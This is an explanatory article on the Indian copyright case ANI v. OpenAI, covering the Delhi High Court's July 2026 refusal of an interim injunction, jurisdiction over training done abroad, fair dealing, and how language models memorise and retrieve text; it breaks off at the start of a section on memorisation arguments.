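# ANI v. OpenAI: the Delhi High Court case on copyright and AI training

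## The suit, the ruling and the background

*ANI v. OpenAI* is a copyright suit that Asian News International (ANI), an Indian news agency, filed in the Delhi High Court in November 2024 against OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. ANI alleges that OpenAI copied its articles without permission to train the language models behind ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT reproduces those articles in its answers. On 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal declined to restrain OpenAI while the suit goes on. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls this India's first ruling on whether a developer infringes copyright when it trains a large language model on protected works.

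The July ruling decides only ANI's request for an interim injunction, a temporary court order that restrains a party until the trial decides the case. Justice Bansal refused the request. His findings are all *prima facie*, meaning that he made them on a first view of the material and they may be revised after a trial. He found that the court can hear the suit, and that Indian copyright law can apply to the training even though OpenAI's servers are in the United States. He also found that ANI had not shown ChatGPT's answers to be copies of its articles, and that storing the articles to train the models did not infringe because it was "fair dealing", a defence in the Indian Copyright Act.

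Both sides have challenged the ruling. A single judge, here Justice Bansal, hears a High Court suit first, and appeals go to a Division Bench of two judges of the same court. ANI has appealed against the refusal. Srivastava (2026), in *Delhi HC seeks OpenAI reply on ANI plea to temporarily restrain ChatGPT*, reports that the Division Bench asked for OpenAI's reply on 15 September 2026 and fixed the next hearing for 5 December. On 21 November OpenAI challenged the finding that Indian law covers training done abroad, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI asks Indian court to rule copyright law cannot cover overseas AI* (2026). As of the day of the hearing, no outcome had been reported. The main suit continues.

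### The parties and the two claims

ANI sells news to other news organisations. It has more than 100 bureaus in India and abroad, according to CMS (2026), an international law firm that tracks the case. Television channels buy edited feeds and made-to-order programmes from ANI, radio stations buy audio clips, and newspapers, magazines and websites buy written reports. In this business, called syndication, one agency writes a report and many outlets publish it.

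ANI's business model is legally relevant for two reasons. Subscribers publish ANI's copy on their own websites, so a program that gathers text from the web can collect it without visiting ANI's site. ANI also earns its money from licences, so if a chatbot gave readers or newsrooms an adequate substitute for the feed, ANI would lose subscriptions. The parties dispute whether any such loss has occurred.

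The Express Tribune reports that Reuters owns 26% of ANI and says it has no part in ANI's business practices or operations. Reuters also produced much of the English-language reporting on the case, including the first accounts of the court filings.

ANI's case has two parts, which the Delhi High Court's *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. v. Open AI OpCo LLC* (2026) treats separately throughout. The training claim is that OpenAI infringed copyright by copying and storing ANI's articles to train its models. The output claim is that ChatGPT's answers reproduce the articles. Either claim could succeed without the other, since a company could copy articles to train a model that never repeats them, and a chatbot that searches the web could reproduce an article that was not in its training data.

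ANI also complained about harm to its reputation. It told the court that OpenAI's services had attributed fabricated news stories to it, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times (2024). According to CMS's summary, OpenAI replied that such "hallucinations" are a limitation of the model and did no actual harm to ANI's reputation. None of the four questions the court framed for the injunction covers this complaint.

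ANI's lawyer, Sidhant Kumar, put the "initial damages" at 20 million rupees, or $236,910 at the time, according to Claims Journal (2024). ANI also wants OpenAI to delete its material. A filing described by The Korea Times alleges that ANI's works are "permanently stored in the memory of ChatGPT" with no programmed deletion. Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026) reports that ANI asked for a pre-trial injunction against storing, reproducing, publishing or otherwise using its content. The damages are small for a company of OpenAI's size, but the orders on storage and use could change how OpenAI works.

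Before the suit began, OpenAI's lawyers in India wrote to ANI that the company had put the agency's website on an internal block list to exclude it from future training. The sources disagree about the month. The emails that Reuters saw give September 2024, while CMS dates both ANI's request and the block to October, and OpenAI's counsel gave October in court. On either date, the block came after the training that ANI complains of. The block covers ANI's own domain, aninews.in, but it is unclear what happens to the same reports on subscribers' sites.

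OpenAI denies any infringement. According to CMS, it argues that copyright protects expression but not facts, that its models do not store or reproduce identical copies, that it used freely available information, and that ChatGPT does not compete with a news agency. It adds that ANI has produced no evidence of lost revenue. It also raises a preliminary objection that Indian courts have no jurisdiction over the training claim.

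### From the first hearing to the judgment

ANI's filing is dated 18 November 2024, and Justice Bansal took up the case the next day. OpenAI's counsel, Amit Sibal, told him that the company had no servers in India and did no training there, so ANI could not sue it in an Indian court. The judge nevertheless registered the suit and issued summons, which another of OpenAI's lawyers accepted on the spot, as the Delhi High Court's first order records.

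ANI also asked for an *ad interim* injunction, an immediate order that would last until the court could hear the injunction request properly. *HC summons OpenAI over ANI's copyright infringement petition* (Kakkar, 2024) reports that the judge refused after learning of the block list. "This requires a detailed hearing," he said. "This is a complex issue." The refusal did not settle any copyright question, but it left OpenAI under no court restraint for the next twenty months.

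On the same day the judge framed four issues. In plain words they ask:

1. whether storing ANI's material to train ChatGPT infringes its copyright;
2. whether using that material to generate answers for users infringes it;
3. whether OpenAI's use qualifies as "fair use" under Section 52 of the Copyright Act;
4. whether Indian courts have jurisdiction, given that the servers are in the United States.

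The third issue mistakenly uses the American term "fair use" instead of "fair dealing", the narrower concept in Section 52. The judge corrects this and reads the issue as referring to fair dealing. The judge also takes the issues out of order, starting with jurisdiction, because without it the court could not decide the others. The output claim comes second because the answer affects whether the training was fair. The judge then considers the first and third issues together, since everyone agreed that storage and the defence to it belonged in one discussion.

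Justice Bansal appointed two *amici curiae*, independent experts who advise the court but have no vote. In the first order, as quoted by ThePrint, he cited the range of issues and the latest technological advances. The amici are Adarsh Ramanujan, a practising copyright lawyer, and Arul George Scaria, a professor at the National Law School of India University. They did not always agree. On whether Indian law applies to training done abroad, Ramanujan sided with ANI and Scaria with OpenAI.

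In an order of 28 January 2025, the Delhi High Court (2025) decided to consider OpenAI's jurisdiction objection together with the injunction. OpenAI might have preferred a ruling on jurisdiction first, since a win there could have removed the training claim without any argument about copyright. The court also decided that the amici would speak first, followed by ANI, OpenAI and any outside bodies it might let in.

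Six such bodies applied to be intervenors, outsiders whom the court allows to argue in a case between others. The judgment describes them and notes which party each broadly supports.

| Intervenor | What it is | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Federation of Indian Publishers | National body of the publishing industry | ANI |
| Digital News Publishers Association (DNPA) | Association of digital news platforms | ANI |
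| Indian Music Industry | Organisation defending the rights of record producers | ANI |
| Flux Labs AI | Start-up that uses generative AI | OpenAI |
| IGAP Project | Think tank on law, policy and new technology | OpenAI |
| Broadband India Forum | Policy forum and think tank | OpenAI |

The DNPA was the most influential intervenor from the news industry. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Faces Copyright Lawsuit in India as Media Firms Claim Content Misuse* reports that it represents about 20 companies, including Network18 and Dainik Bhaskar, and names the Indian Express, the Hindustan Times and NDTV as taking part. The Times of India is a member but did not join them. According to the court's records, the publishers applied to intervene in ANI's suit, although Outlook Business describes this as a lawsuit against OpenAI. An intervenor has no claim of its own and cannot win damages.

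Justice Bansal admitted all six on 4 July 2025 but confined them to the legal issues he had framed. They could argue about what the Copyright Act means, but not add complaints about their own books, songs or articles. According to CMS, counsel for the DNPA told the court in early August 2025, "Physical newspapers are disappearing, digital news will disappear, and only ChatGPT will remain." Flux Labs, on the other side, replied that tools like ChatGPT compile public information and do not reproduce works word for word.

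The Delhi High Court heard argument on the injunction over thirteen months, from 21 February 2025 to 27 March 2026. Its judgment lists 21 dates of submissions, whereas CMS counts 32 hearings before Justice Bansal. The CMS figure is probably higher because it includes every listing of the case, while the judgment lists only days of argument and omits, for instance, the first hearing in November 2024 and the January 2025 sitting.

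On 27 March 2026 the judge reserved judgment, meaning that the arguments had ended and he would announce his decision later. Some reports wrongly put this step in April. The first page of the judgment gives 27 March, and so does *Training ChatGPT on Copyrighted Works Prima Facie Protected Under Indian Copyright Act*, a report by the lawyer Shivam Kaushik from the day of the ruling. The confusion may have arisen because the judge let the parties file final written submissions after the last hearing, and Professor Scaria's are dated 2 April.

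Seventeen weeks later, Justice Bansal pronounced the decision in open court, in a 135-page judgment. A correction on 27 July changed a mistaken citation in paragraph 80 from *Bartz v. Anthropic* to *Kadrey v. Meta*, both American cases about AI training. The corrected copy of the Delhi High Court's *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. v. Open AI OpCo LLC* (2026) opens with the correction order. The change affects no finding, but both versions are in circulation, and anyone quoting paragraph 80 needs the corrected one.

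### What the Copyright Act provides

The Copyright Act dates from 1957. Parliament has amended it several times but, as the judge remarks early in the ruling, never with language models in mind. Most of the case concerns three of its sections.

Section 14 defines copyright as a set of exclusive rights, which are things only the owner may do or allow others to do. For a literary work, which includes a news article, they cover reproducing the work, issuing copies to the public, communicating it to the public, translating it and adapting it. The reproduction right matters most here. Section 14(a)(i) covers reproducing the work in any material form, and expressly includes storing it in any medium by electronic means. Read literally, this means that saving an article to a server needs the owner's permission, even if nobody opens the file.

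That wording allows ANI to bring a claim over training by showing only that OpenAI put its articles into the model, whatever came out. The scope of the wording is disputed. The intervenors on ANI's side argued that infringement happens on download, and that keeping a copy even for "a transient moment" is enough. Flux Labs argued that storage alone does not infringe if no substantial part is reproduced. OpenAI compared training to reading, and argued that Indian law does not forbid the mere use of data.

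Under Section 51, a person infringes copyright by doing, without a licence, something that the Act reserves to the owner. The plaintiff therefore points to a right under Section 14 and an unlicensed act under Section 51.

The Supreme Court held in *R.G. Anand v. Delux Films*, a case about a play and a film, that copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea but not the idea itself. Courts treat facts the same way as ideas. A news report is largely facts, so anyone may repeat that a minister resigned on Tuesday, but the agency owns the reporter's sentences and, to some extent, the selection and arrangement of the facts. For its claim about ChatGPT's output, ANI must therefore show substantial similarity, which means that an answer resembles the protected expression in ANI's article closely enough to infringe it. A shared subject is not enough.

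According to the court, OpenAI did not dispute that ANI's articles and interviews are "original literary works", the category that Section 14 protects. It did dispute ANI's ownership of them, arguing that an interview belongs to the person who gives it. ANI responded with employment and service contracts and affidavits from the authors. CMS reports that the judge accepted ANI's ownership *prima facie*, based on a services agreement that names ANI as owner of what its personnel write.

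Section 52 contains the exceptions. It is a long list of acts that do not infringe copyright, and the first entry, Section 52(1)(a), is fair dealing. The clause protects a fair dealing with any work other than a computer program, provided that the dealing serves one of three purposes:

- private or personal use, including research;
- criticism or review;
- the reporting of current events and current affairs.

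An explanation attached to the clause adds that storing a work electronically for one of these purposes does not infringe either. This helps OpenAI, since the training claim is about storage, but only if the storage was for one of the listed purposes. OpenAI relies on the first, "private or personal use, including research", so a good part of the case depends on whether a company building a commercial chatbot is engaged in such use.

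The court therefore applies two tests in order. Under the purpose test, it decides whether the use serves a purpose on the list. If it does, the court decides under the fairness test whether the use is fair. A defendant who fails the purpose test loses the defence, however harmless or beneficial the use may be.

In the United States, fair use under Section 107 of the Copyright Act is open to any purpose. The statute lists purposes such as criticism, teaching and research only as examples, and courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for it. An American defendant can therefore argue that a use nobody foresaw when Congress wrote the law is fair, whereas in India a new kind of use must first fit a purpose already listed in the statute. *Asian News International (ANI) sues OpenAI for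 copyright infringement in India* (2024), published on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that follows AI copyright cases, pointed to the narrower Indian provision the day after the first hearing. ANI has since made the closed list a main ground of its appeal.

The contrast also limits how much either side can rely on foreign rulings. Lawyers on both sides cited many, from New York, California, Munich and London. The Delhi High Court says that courts in uncharted areas often look to foreign judgments, but cautions that the legislation behind those judgments may be quite different from India's. An American finding that training is fair use doesn't settle whether it passes India's purpose test, because American law has no such test.

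### How the court described the technology

The judgment describes how large language models work in about four pages before turning to the law. The description draws on what the parties and the amici told the judge and on general knowledge. Its footnotes cite a standard textbook by Daniel Jurafsky and James Martin, several law articles and, for one part, an explanatory page by Amazon Web Services. No witness had been cross-examined. The description is broadly sound, and it matters to the legal analysis because copying might occur at each stage where text moves or changes form.

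A language model predicts the next word in a text by assigning a probability to every word that could follow the words so far. If those words are w₁ to wₙ, the model computes P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₙ) for each possible next word. For example, after "The central bank left interest rates", a well-trained model might give "unchanged" a probability of 0.8 and "at" 0.05, and spread the rest over thousands of other words.

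To train a model, a developer first collects hundreds of billions of words of text, mostly by scraping, which means having a program visit web pages and save what is on them. Site owners can signal that they do not want such programs to visit. Much of the text comes from ready-made collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the developer also includes books, articles, blog posts and licensed material. Automated filters then score the documents for quality and remove toxic or unsuitable ones. The developer stores a copy of everything that remains, and the training claim is mainly about this copy.

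Next the developer's software cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of one, and gives each token a number. It then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that captures part of its meaning. Tokens that people use in similar ways end up with similar vectors, so the vector for "minister" is closer to the one for "secretary" than to the one for "monsoon".

The model now practises. It receives a stretch of text with a word or a sequence of words hidden, predicts what belongs there, and has its prediction compared with the original. After each comparison an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, so that the correct word would have scored a little higher. Over an enormous number of repetitions the predictions improve. (The judgment speaks of "masked" words, which suits an older family of models better. Models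 of the GPT type see the text up to a certain point and predict what comes next. Nothing in the ruling seems to depend on the difference.)

The hardest technical question in the case is what remains of an article in a model after training. The parameters do not store ANI's reports as separate documents that someone could look up. But a model trained on many copies of a passage may assign such high probabilities to its exact words that it reproduces the passage. Memorisation is a model's retention of passages of its training text closely enough to reproduce them, and regurgitation is the act of reproducing them. This matters for ANI because its reports are syndicated to many sites, so a model's training text may contain many copies of them. ANI says its articles were memorised, but the court was not persuaded.

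After the main training, the developer fine-tunes the model by training it further on instructions paired with good responses, so that it learns to answer a question or summarise a document instead of just continuing the text. Further adjustment makes its answers more useful and less likely to cause harm or offence. When a user types a prompt, the model produces its reply one token at a time. It draws each token from the probabilities it has computed, so the same question can get differently worded answers.

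A model that works this way has no information about events after its training text was gathered. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, supplies that information by fetching outside documents when a user asks a question. The system uses the prompt to search an external source, such as the web or a database, and gives the model the results along with the question. The model then writes an answer, using its training for language and general knowledge and the fetched documents for the particulars. ChatGPT usually answers questions about the day's news this way.

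The two routes raise very different copyright questions. If an answer resembles an ANI article because the model memorised it, the resemblance is evidence of what the model's parameters retained from training. If ChatGPT instead fetched the article just before answering, the resemblance is not evidence of memorisation, and the question is whether the answer copied too much of the article's wording. The judge held *prima facie* that the answers ANI complained of came from retrieval.

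The judgment is harder to follow because the judge, for convenience, uses "LLM" and "ChatGPT" interchangeably, and writes "ChatGPT search" only when he means the search function. An LLM is the trained predictor, while ChatGPT is a product that combines an LLM with other software, including the software that retrieves material for RAG. A sentence in the judgment about what "ChatGPT" stores or produces may therefore concern the model's parameters, the search function or both, and readers can tell which only from the context.

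### What ANI had to show to get an injunction

A civil suit in India can take years, and the plaintiff may suffer harm in the meantime. Order XXXIX, Rules 1 and 2 of the Code of Civil Procedure therefore allow a court to restrain the defendant before trial. Because the judge acts on documents and argument alone, the order may stop someone who was doing nothing wrong. Indian courts guard against this by requiring the applicant to meet three conditions.

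The first condition is a *prima facie* case. ANI had to persuade the judge that, on the material before him, its claim looked strong enough to justify protection, but it did not have to prove infringement as it would at trial. All four framed issues bear on this condition, and they take up most of the judgment.

The second factor is the balance of convenience, for which the judge compares what each side would suffer if he decided wrongly. OpenAI might have to remove material from its systems or change a service that many people use if he granted an unjustified injunction. If he wrongly refused one, ANI's articles would remain in use without payment until the end of the trial.

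The third condition, irreparable injury, means harm that money cannot later repair. A plaintiff whose only loss is an unpaid licence fee can usually wait, because the court can award the fee with interest after the trial. ANI had put a figure on its initial damages from the start, which made it harder to argue that damages awarded after the trial would come too late. The block list also weakened the case for urgency, since OpenAI could say that it had already stopped taking new material from ANI's site.

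Justice Bansal held that ANI had not made out a *prima facie* case. Kaushik reports that he added that an injunction would cause irreparable injury to OpenAI and to the public at large. The refusal of an injunction does not declare OpenAI's training lawful or give OpenAI a licence to use ANI's articles. If ANI proves its case at trial, the court can still award damages for the whole period and order a permanent injunction.

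## Whether Indian law reaches training done in the United States

OpenAI's objection that its servers are in the United States raises two separate questions, whether a Delhi court may hear ANI's suit and whether the Indian Copyright Act governs copying done on American machines. A court may have jurisdiction over a defendant and still find that its own country's statute does not cover what the defendant did. One example is *GEMA v. Suno*, a suit brought in Munich by the German music-rights society GEMA against an American company that generates songs with AI. Transnational Litigation Blog's *German Court Decides U.S. Copyright Claims* reports that the court took the case and then applied American copyright law to what Suno had done in America.

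Justice Bansal considered only the Indian Act. He decided both questions in ANI's favour, *prima facie*, in about four pages of his own reasoning. His conclusion that the court can hear the suit is well supported, but his conclusion on the Act's reach is much weaker, and OpenAI is now challenging it.

### The court's power to hear the suit

Section 20 of India's Code of Civil Procedure allows an ordinary civil suit to be filed where the defendant resides or carries on business, or where the cause of action (the facts that entitle the plaintiff to sue) arises wholly or in part. Section 62(2) of the Copyright Act also lets copyright owners sue where they themselves reside or carry on business, whatever the Code provides.

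The Supreme Court explained in *Indian Performing Rights Society v. Sanjay Dalia* (2015) that Parliament did not want distance to deter owners from suing. But the court also held that an owner whose head office is in the place where the dispute arose must sue there, not at a remote branch office.

ANI's registered office and principal place of business are in Delhi, which OpenAI did not dispute, and the Delhi High Court held that this was enough to give it jurisdiction under Section 62(2). Justice Bansal found that Section 20 was satisfied too, because OpenAI admits that it offers ChatGPT to subscribers in Delhi, and the answers ANI complains of appeared there when ANI entered its prompts.

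Few lawyers had expected OpenAI to win this point. Chaturvedi, Kalra and Vengattil reported for Reuters in January 2025 that OpenAI charged an 18% Indian tax on its paid plans and counted India as its second biggest market. Dharmendra Chatur, a lawyer whose firm advises foreign technology companies, told them that OpenAI was making "a pre-Internet era argument". Six other lawyers agreed that Indian judges could hear the case. Both amici also agreed.

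According to Chaturvedi and colleagues, OpenAI relied on a 2009 ruling that a court does not gain jurisdiction over a foreign defendant merely because people in India can open its website. That description matches *Banyan Tree Holding v. A. Murali Krishna Reddy*, a Division Bench decision from that year about a trade name used on a website. The bench required "purposeful availment", meaning that the defendant deliberately sought commercial dealings with people in the court's area. OpenAI sells subscriptions in India, so the test helps ANI, and the DNPA and the Indian Music Industry both cited the case against OpenAI. By the end of the argument, OpenAI made the narrower claim that purposeful availment could not give the court jurisdiction over a cause of action that arose outside India.

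SpicyIP's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026), a post on an Indian intellectual property blog, criticizes the ruling on Section 20 because it might give a court jurisdiction wherever a company markets its chatbot and the plaintiff prompts it, which would encourage forum shopping. The concern is fair where a plaintiff relies on Section 20 alone, since a publisher in Chennai could travel to Delhi, type its prompts there and try to sue. *Banyan Tree* offers some protection, because the bench in that case refused to count a trap transaction that the plaintiff had set up. ANI does not need its prompts to establish jurisdiction, because its head office already entitles it to sue in Delhi.

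OpenAI also invoked ChatGPT's terms of use, in which users agree to take disputes to the courts of San Francisco. The judgment records this argument against the output claim only. ANI replied that infringement does not depend on any contract between OpenAI and its users, and that a contract cannot waive the right to sue under Section 62. The waiver point is debatable because Indian courts often enforce clauses that choose a forum. But ANI is suing as the owner of the articles, and it would have the same claim if someone else had typed the prompts. Justice Bansal upheld jurisdiction without discussing the terms in his analysis, and OpenAI could raise that omission on appeal.

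His analysis also omits two defences that CMS lists. OpenAI pleaded that the suit combines several causes of action, some of which are not "commercial disputes" and so fall outside the jurisdiction of the court's commercial division. It also pleaded that it neither owns nor leases the servers that hold the training data. Who owns the servers seems irrelevant, because liability depends on who did the copying.

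### From access in India to storage in America

The question of whether the Copyright Act applies outside India concerns only the training claim. Nobody disputed that the training took place abroad. OpenAI argued that ANI had joined two causes of action and had to establish jurisdiction for each. It added that the Act extends only to India under Section 1(2), and that jurisdiction over the output claim would not give the Delhi court jurisdiction over the training claim.

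Justice Bansal accepted that the Act has no force outside India. He got round the difficulty by treating the alleged infringement as a sequence:

1. OpenAI accesses ANI's articles from India.
2. It transmits them abroad.
3. It stores them on servers in the United States.

He called the storage a "terminal step", and held that the Act does not require a court to examine only that step and ignore the ones before it. Otherwise, he reasoned, infringers could evade Indian copyright law by moving the last step to a foreign server.

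The judge's chain closely follows a submission by Ramanujan, who urged him to consider the training process as a whole, including the access and transmission from India that come before any storage overseas. Scaria, siding with OpenAI, argued that all of the training happens abroad and that taking data from India does not by itself make the training subject to the Indian Act.

The worry about evasion is reasonable for a company in Bengaluru that rents a server in Singapore to scrape Indian newspapers, but weaker for an American company that trains its models in America. A developer beyond the reach of the Indian Act is still subject to copyright law elsewhere. The United States protects Indian works by treaty, so ANI could sue there, though this would cost more and ANI would face the American fair use defence.

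The main problem with the chain is that it joins different kinds of acts. The storage, which section 14 expressly reserves to the copyright owner, happened in America. The step in India was opening a web page, which is not among the listed exclusive rights. The judge therefore used a step in India that may well be lawful to bring a step in America under an Indian statute. SpicyIP finds the implications of the phrase "terminal step" unclear. *Llama in India*, a commentary on the technology law blog TechnoLlama, calls the single-chain reasoning the only dubious part of the ruling.

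Under this reasoning, much also depends on where a website is hosted. A crawler that copies an Indian newspaper's pages reaches into India if the pages are on a server in Mumbai, but if they are on a server in Singapore, it does not, and the first link in the chain is missing. Srinivas and Vinu read the ruling as covering conduct abroad as long as some link in the chain is in India, so it might apply to a foreign developer with no Indian customers.

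In this part of the judgment, Justice Bansal makes no finding on where the copies of ANI's reports were hosted when OpenAI collected them. Some may have come from subscribers' sites. If others came from Common Crawl, the American web archive, then the archive's crawler accessed them in India and OpenAI copied them from an American source.

He gave another reason for applying the Act, which commentators tend to merge with the chain. ChatGPT's answers depend on its training and appear in Delhi, so he declined to separate the two claims. This reason does rest on something that undoubtedly happened in India. But it fits poorly with his later finding that the answers ANI complained of came from live retrieval and not from memorised articles. If that is right, those answers are connected to the American training only through the model's general ability to write. The model acquired that ability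 from all of its training text, so the same reasoning would connect every work in the training data to every answer.

Justice Bansal held that "it cannot be said at this stage" that the training claim would apply the Act outside India. The claim can therefore proceed to trial, but he did not rule that Indian law governs training abroad, although some summaries say he did. The Indian law firm AZB & Partners (2026) is more careful and reports only that the overseas location of the servers was not decisive.

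### The two Delhi precedents

Justice Bansal relied on two earlier decisions of his own court, and neither decided whether the Act covers copying that happens wholly abroad.

*Blueberry Books* is the closer of the two. A Delhi publisher found that an app called "Story Time for Kids" had copied four of its children's stories, and it sued the app's maker and several companies whose platforms offered the app, including Amazon. Amazon answered that its app store served only customers in the United States, where 33 downloads had brought in about $25. A single judge removed Amazon from the suit, but Justice S. Ravindra Bhat (2016), writing for a Division Bench, restored it in *Blueberry Books & Ors. vs Google India Pvt. Ltd & Ors*.

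By Amazon's account, its part in the infringement happened entirely in America. Justice Bhat called the territorial scope of the Copyright Act "undeniable", but held that a company doing business in Delhi can be sued there even if the infringing act took place elsewhere, because Section 20 lists the defendant's business and the cause of action as alternative grounds for jurisdiction. This strongly supports hearing ANI's suit.

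He decided almost nothing about whether the Act reached the American downloads. He wrote that Amazon's version of the facts was contested and that accepting it before trial would be unfair to the publisher. (Justice Bansal quotes this passage as paragraph 27, but it is paragraph 20 in the copy on Indian Kanoon, a legal database.) Justice Bansal is right that the bench did not uphold Amazon's argument, but it did not reject the argument either. The reason for leaving the question to trial also does not apply in ANI's case, where both sides accept that the training took place abroad.

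The other precedent is Justice Prathiba M. Singh's judgment in *Neetu Singh & Anr. v. Telegram FZ LLC & Ors* (2022). Neetu Singh, who writes textbooks for Indian competitive examinations, found people distributing her books and lectures through channels on the messaging app Telegram. Whenever Telegram blocked a channel, a nearly identical one appeared, sometimes the next day. She asked the court to make Telegram reveal who ran the channels. Amit Sibal, now OpenAI's lead counsel, represented Telegram and argued that the data was stored in Singapore, where the law forbade disclosure.

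Justice Singh rejected the objection, but she had found that the infringement happened in Delhi, where the copies were circulating. She thought the infringers were probably in India too, since the material concerned Indian examinations. Only Telegram's records were abroad. She also feared that the author would have no remedy against anonymous sellers, whereas ANI knows whom to sue.

OpenAI pointed out that the infringement in *Neetu Singh* took place within the court's territory. Justice Bansal acknowledged that the material had circulated in Delhi but held the reasoning "fully applicable" to ANI's case. The reasoning does apply to the output claim, because ChatGPT shows its answers to people in Delhi. For the training claim, *Neetu Singh* supports the policy that a company should not avoid copyright claims by choosing where to put its servers, but it contains no holding about copies made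 and kept overseas.

### How courts in London and Munich handled foreign training

Scaria cited *Getty Images v. Stability AI* to support his view. Getty, a photograph agency, sued the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion in London, but dropped its training claim during the trial in June 2025 because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. The Delhi judgment cites an earlier procedural ruling in the same case. Justice Bansal recorded Scaria's submission but did not address it in his analysis.

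He could have answered that an abandoned claim sets no precedent, and that the English court never had to decide whether taking pictures from British websites would have been enough. Still, Getty's decision to drop the claim suggests that its lawyers saw little hope in suing over foreign training.

Getty continued with a different claim, that Stability had infringed by importing into the UK a model that was itself an infringing copy. The High Court in London rejected this claim in November 2025 because the model did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures, but the court later gave Getty permission to appeal on the point.

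The Munich court accepted a similar idea in *GEMA v. Suno*. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* reports that the court held songs memorised in models on German servers to be infringing reproductions under German law, even though the training took place outside the European Union. The law firm adds that only collecting societies such as GEMA could invoke the court's jurisdiction over Suno's acts in America, and that the judgment is not final.

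Such an argument avoids the territorial problem because it depends on where the model is, not where the developer trained it. But ANI would struggle to use it, because it would have to show that the model retained ANI's articles, which Justice Bansal did not accept, and that a copy of the model was in India, where OpenAI says it has no servers.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers who put general-purpose models on the European market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and a recital extends the duty to models trained outside the EU. The Indian Copyright Act contains no such rule.

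### OpenAI's challenge to the finding

OpenAI won in July but is contesting part of the ruling, probably because ANI is appealing the fair dealing finding. If the Division Bench reversed that finding, OpenAI's main defence against the training claim would become its argument that Indian law does not reach training done in the United States.

In its filing of 21 November 2026, according to The Express Tribune, OpenAI argued that access to an article is not in itself an infringement, and that training on foreign servers falls outside Indian law. OpenAI wrote that the training claim "admittedly concerns acts occurring entirely outside the territory of India". ANI responded that Indian law applies because the training starts with taking content from its website in India.

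OpenAI is right that the Act gives owners no general power over who looks at their work, so ANI's response needs more support. The best reply starts from the fact that a crawler cannot look at an article without receiving a copy of it. The crawler sends a request, a server returns the text, and the crawler's own machine saves it. Parliament seems to have regarded even fleeting copies like these as reproductions, since Section 52 contains separate exceptions for "transient or incidental" storage. Those exceptions would not cover OpenAI, because it kept what it fetched.

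On this view, OpenAI fetched and saved the articles in one automated act of copying, rather than reading them innocently first and copying them later. The original was in India and the stored copy in America, but the Act does not require every part of an infringement to take place in India.

OpenAI can answer that a copy is made where someone fixes the work. If a person in Delhi reads a manuscript aloud over the telephone and a typist in Boston takes it down, the typescript is made in Boston, even if the call was essential. OpenAI seems to have the stronger argument on the wording of Section 14, because the rights at stake are to reproduce and store a work, and Justice Bansal placed the storage in the United States. ANI's case would be stronger with evidence that OpenAI or someone acting for it made copies in India in the process. A trial could produce such evidence, which is an argument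 for leaving the question open until then.

If OpenAI wins, ANI and other Indian publishers may be unable to sue in Indian courts over training done abroad. They could still sue over answers that reproduce their work for users in India.

### The American duty to keep training data

Even if a court can hear the suit and apply the Act, it has to decide what it can usefully order. ANI wants OpenAI to delete ANI's articles. Reuters' *ANIs Copyright Dispute Exceeds Indian Jurisdiction, OpenAI Tells Court* (2025) describes a January 2025 filing in which OpenAI said that an order to remove training data would conflict with its legal obligations in the United States, because American law requires it to preserve the data while legal proceedings are under way. Parties to American lawsuits must generally keep material that may be evidence, and a lawsuit by *The New York Times* against OpenAI over its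 training data had been pending since December 2023.

The duty to keep evidence is a good reason not to order immediate destruction, but it does not justify refusing every order, since it does not give OpenAI permission to keep using that evidence. A court could order OpenAI to set ANI's articles apart, keep them only for the litigation, and train no further models on them. The conflict would also end when the American cases do. So far it is hypothetical, because Justice Bansal refused the injunction and did not have to draft an order.

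Enforcement could still be difficult. An Indian intellectual property lawyer told Chaturvedi and colleagues that OpenAI might later argue that any order would need to be enforced abroad. But a company with millions of Indian users has its own reasons to comply. Telegram made similar arguments about foreign servers and foreign law, but handed over the details once the Delhi court ordered it to.

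## Whether ChatGPT memorised ANI's articles

Deleting ANI's articles from OpenAI's training data would not remove whatever the models had already retained from them. Justice Bansal found, *prima facie*, that ANI had not shown that the models memorised its reports, because ANI published all its example articles after OpenAI had finished training the models. This is a good reason to reject the examples, but it leaves open whether the models memorised ANI's older articles.

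### How a model can reproduce text it does not store

A language model writes one token at a time, so the chance that it reproduces a passage exactly is the product of its chances of choosing each token correctly:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

In ordinary prose many continuations are plausible, so the chance of reproducing a passage exactly shrinks quickly with its length. If the model gives each correct token a 50% chance, it will produce fifty in a row about once in a thousand trillion attempts. At 99%, it will succeed about 60% of the time. Training can raise the probabilities that far for a particular passage, in which case the model has memorised it.

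Repetition makes memorisation more likely. A text that appears once in training usually has only a faint effect on a model's parameters, and adjustments for other texts blur it, but hundreds of copies all push the parameters towards the same words. *Hubble* (2025), a study using models built for research on memorisation, tested the effect of repetition with pairs of paraphrases, only one of which went into the training data. After as few as four copies, the models began to assign a higher probability to the wording they were trained on, though this is still far from reciting a passage.

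*Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (2026) examined a model that recommends Japanese news stories by generating their titles. Titles that appeared more often in the training data were more likely to be reproduced word for word, with a correlation of about 0.30. Repetition accounted for only about 9% of the variation, and the study covers headlines rather than whole articles.

Syndication can put many copies of an ANI report into the training data. Developers can remove duplicates before training, but subscribers' small edits make the copies harder to recognise. The judgment's account of data preparation mentions filters for quality and safety but not for duplicates.

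Developers can also reduce memorisation by changing the training itself. *Apertus* (2025) describes models whose training skipped some tokens, so that they were never trained to reproduce a complete passage. The developers repeated extracts from Project Gutenberg books in the training data, and the models' verbatim recall stayed at its baseline level however often an extract appeared. Whether OpenAI's models memorised ANI's reports therefore depends partly on how OpenAI prepared its data and trained the models, and the judge had little information about either.

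### The arguments about memorisation

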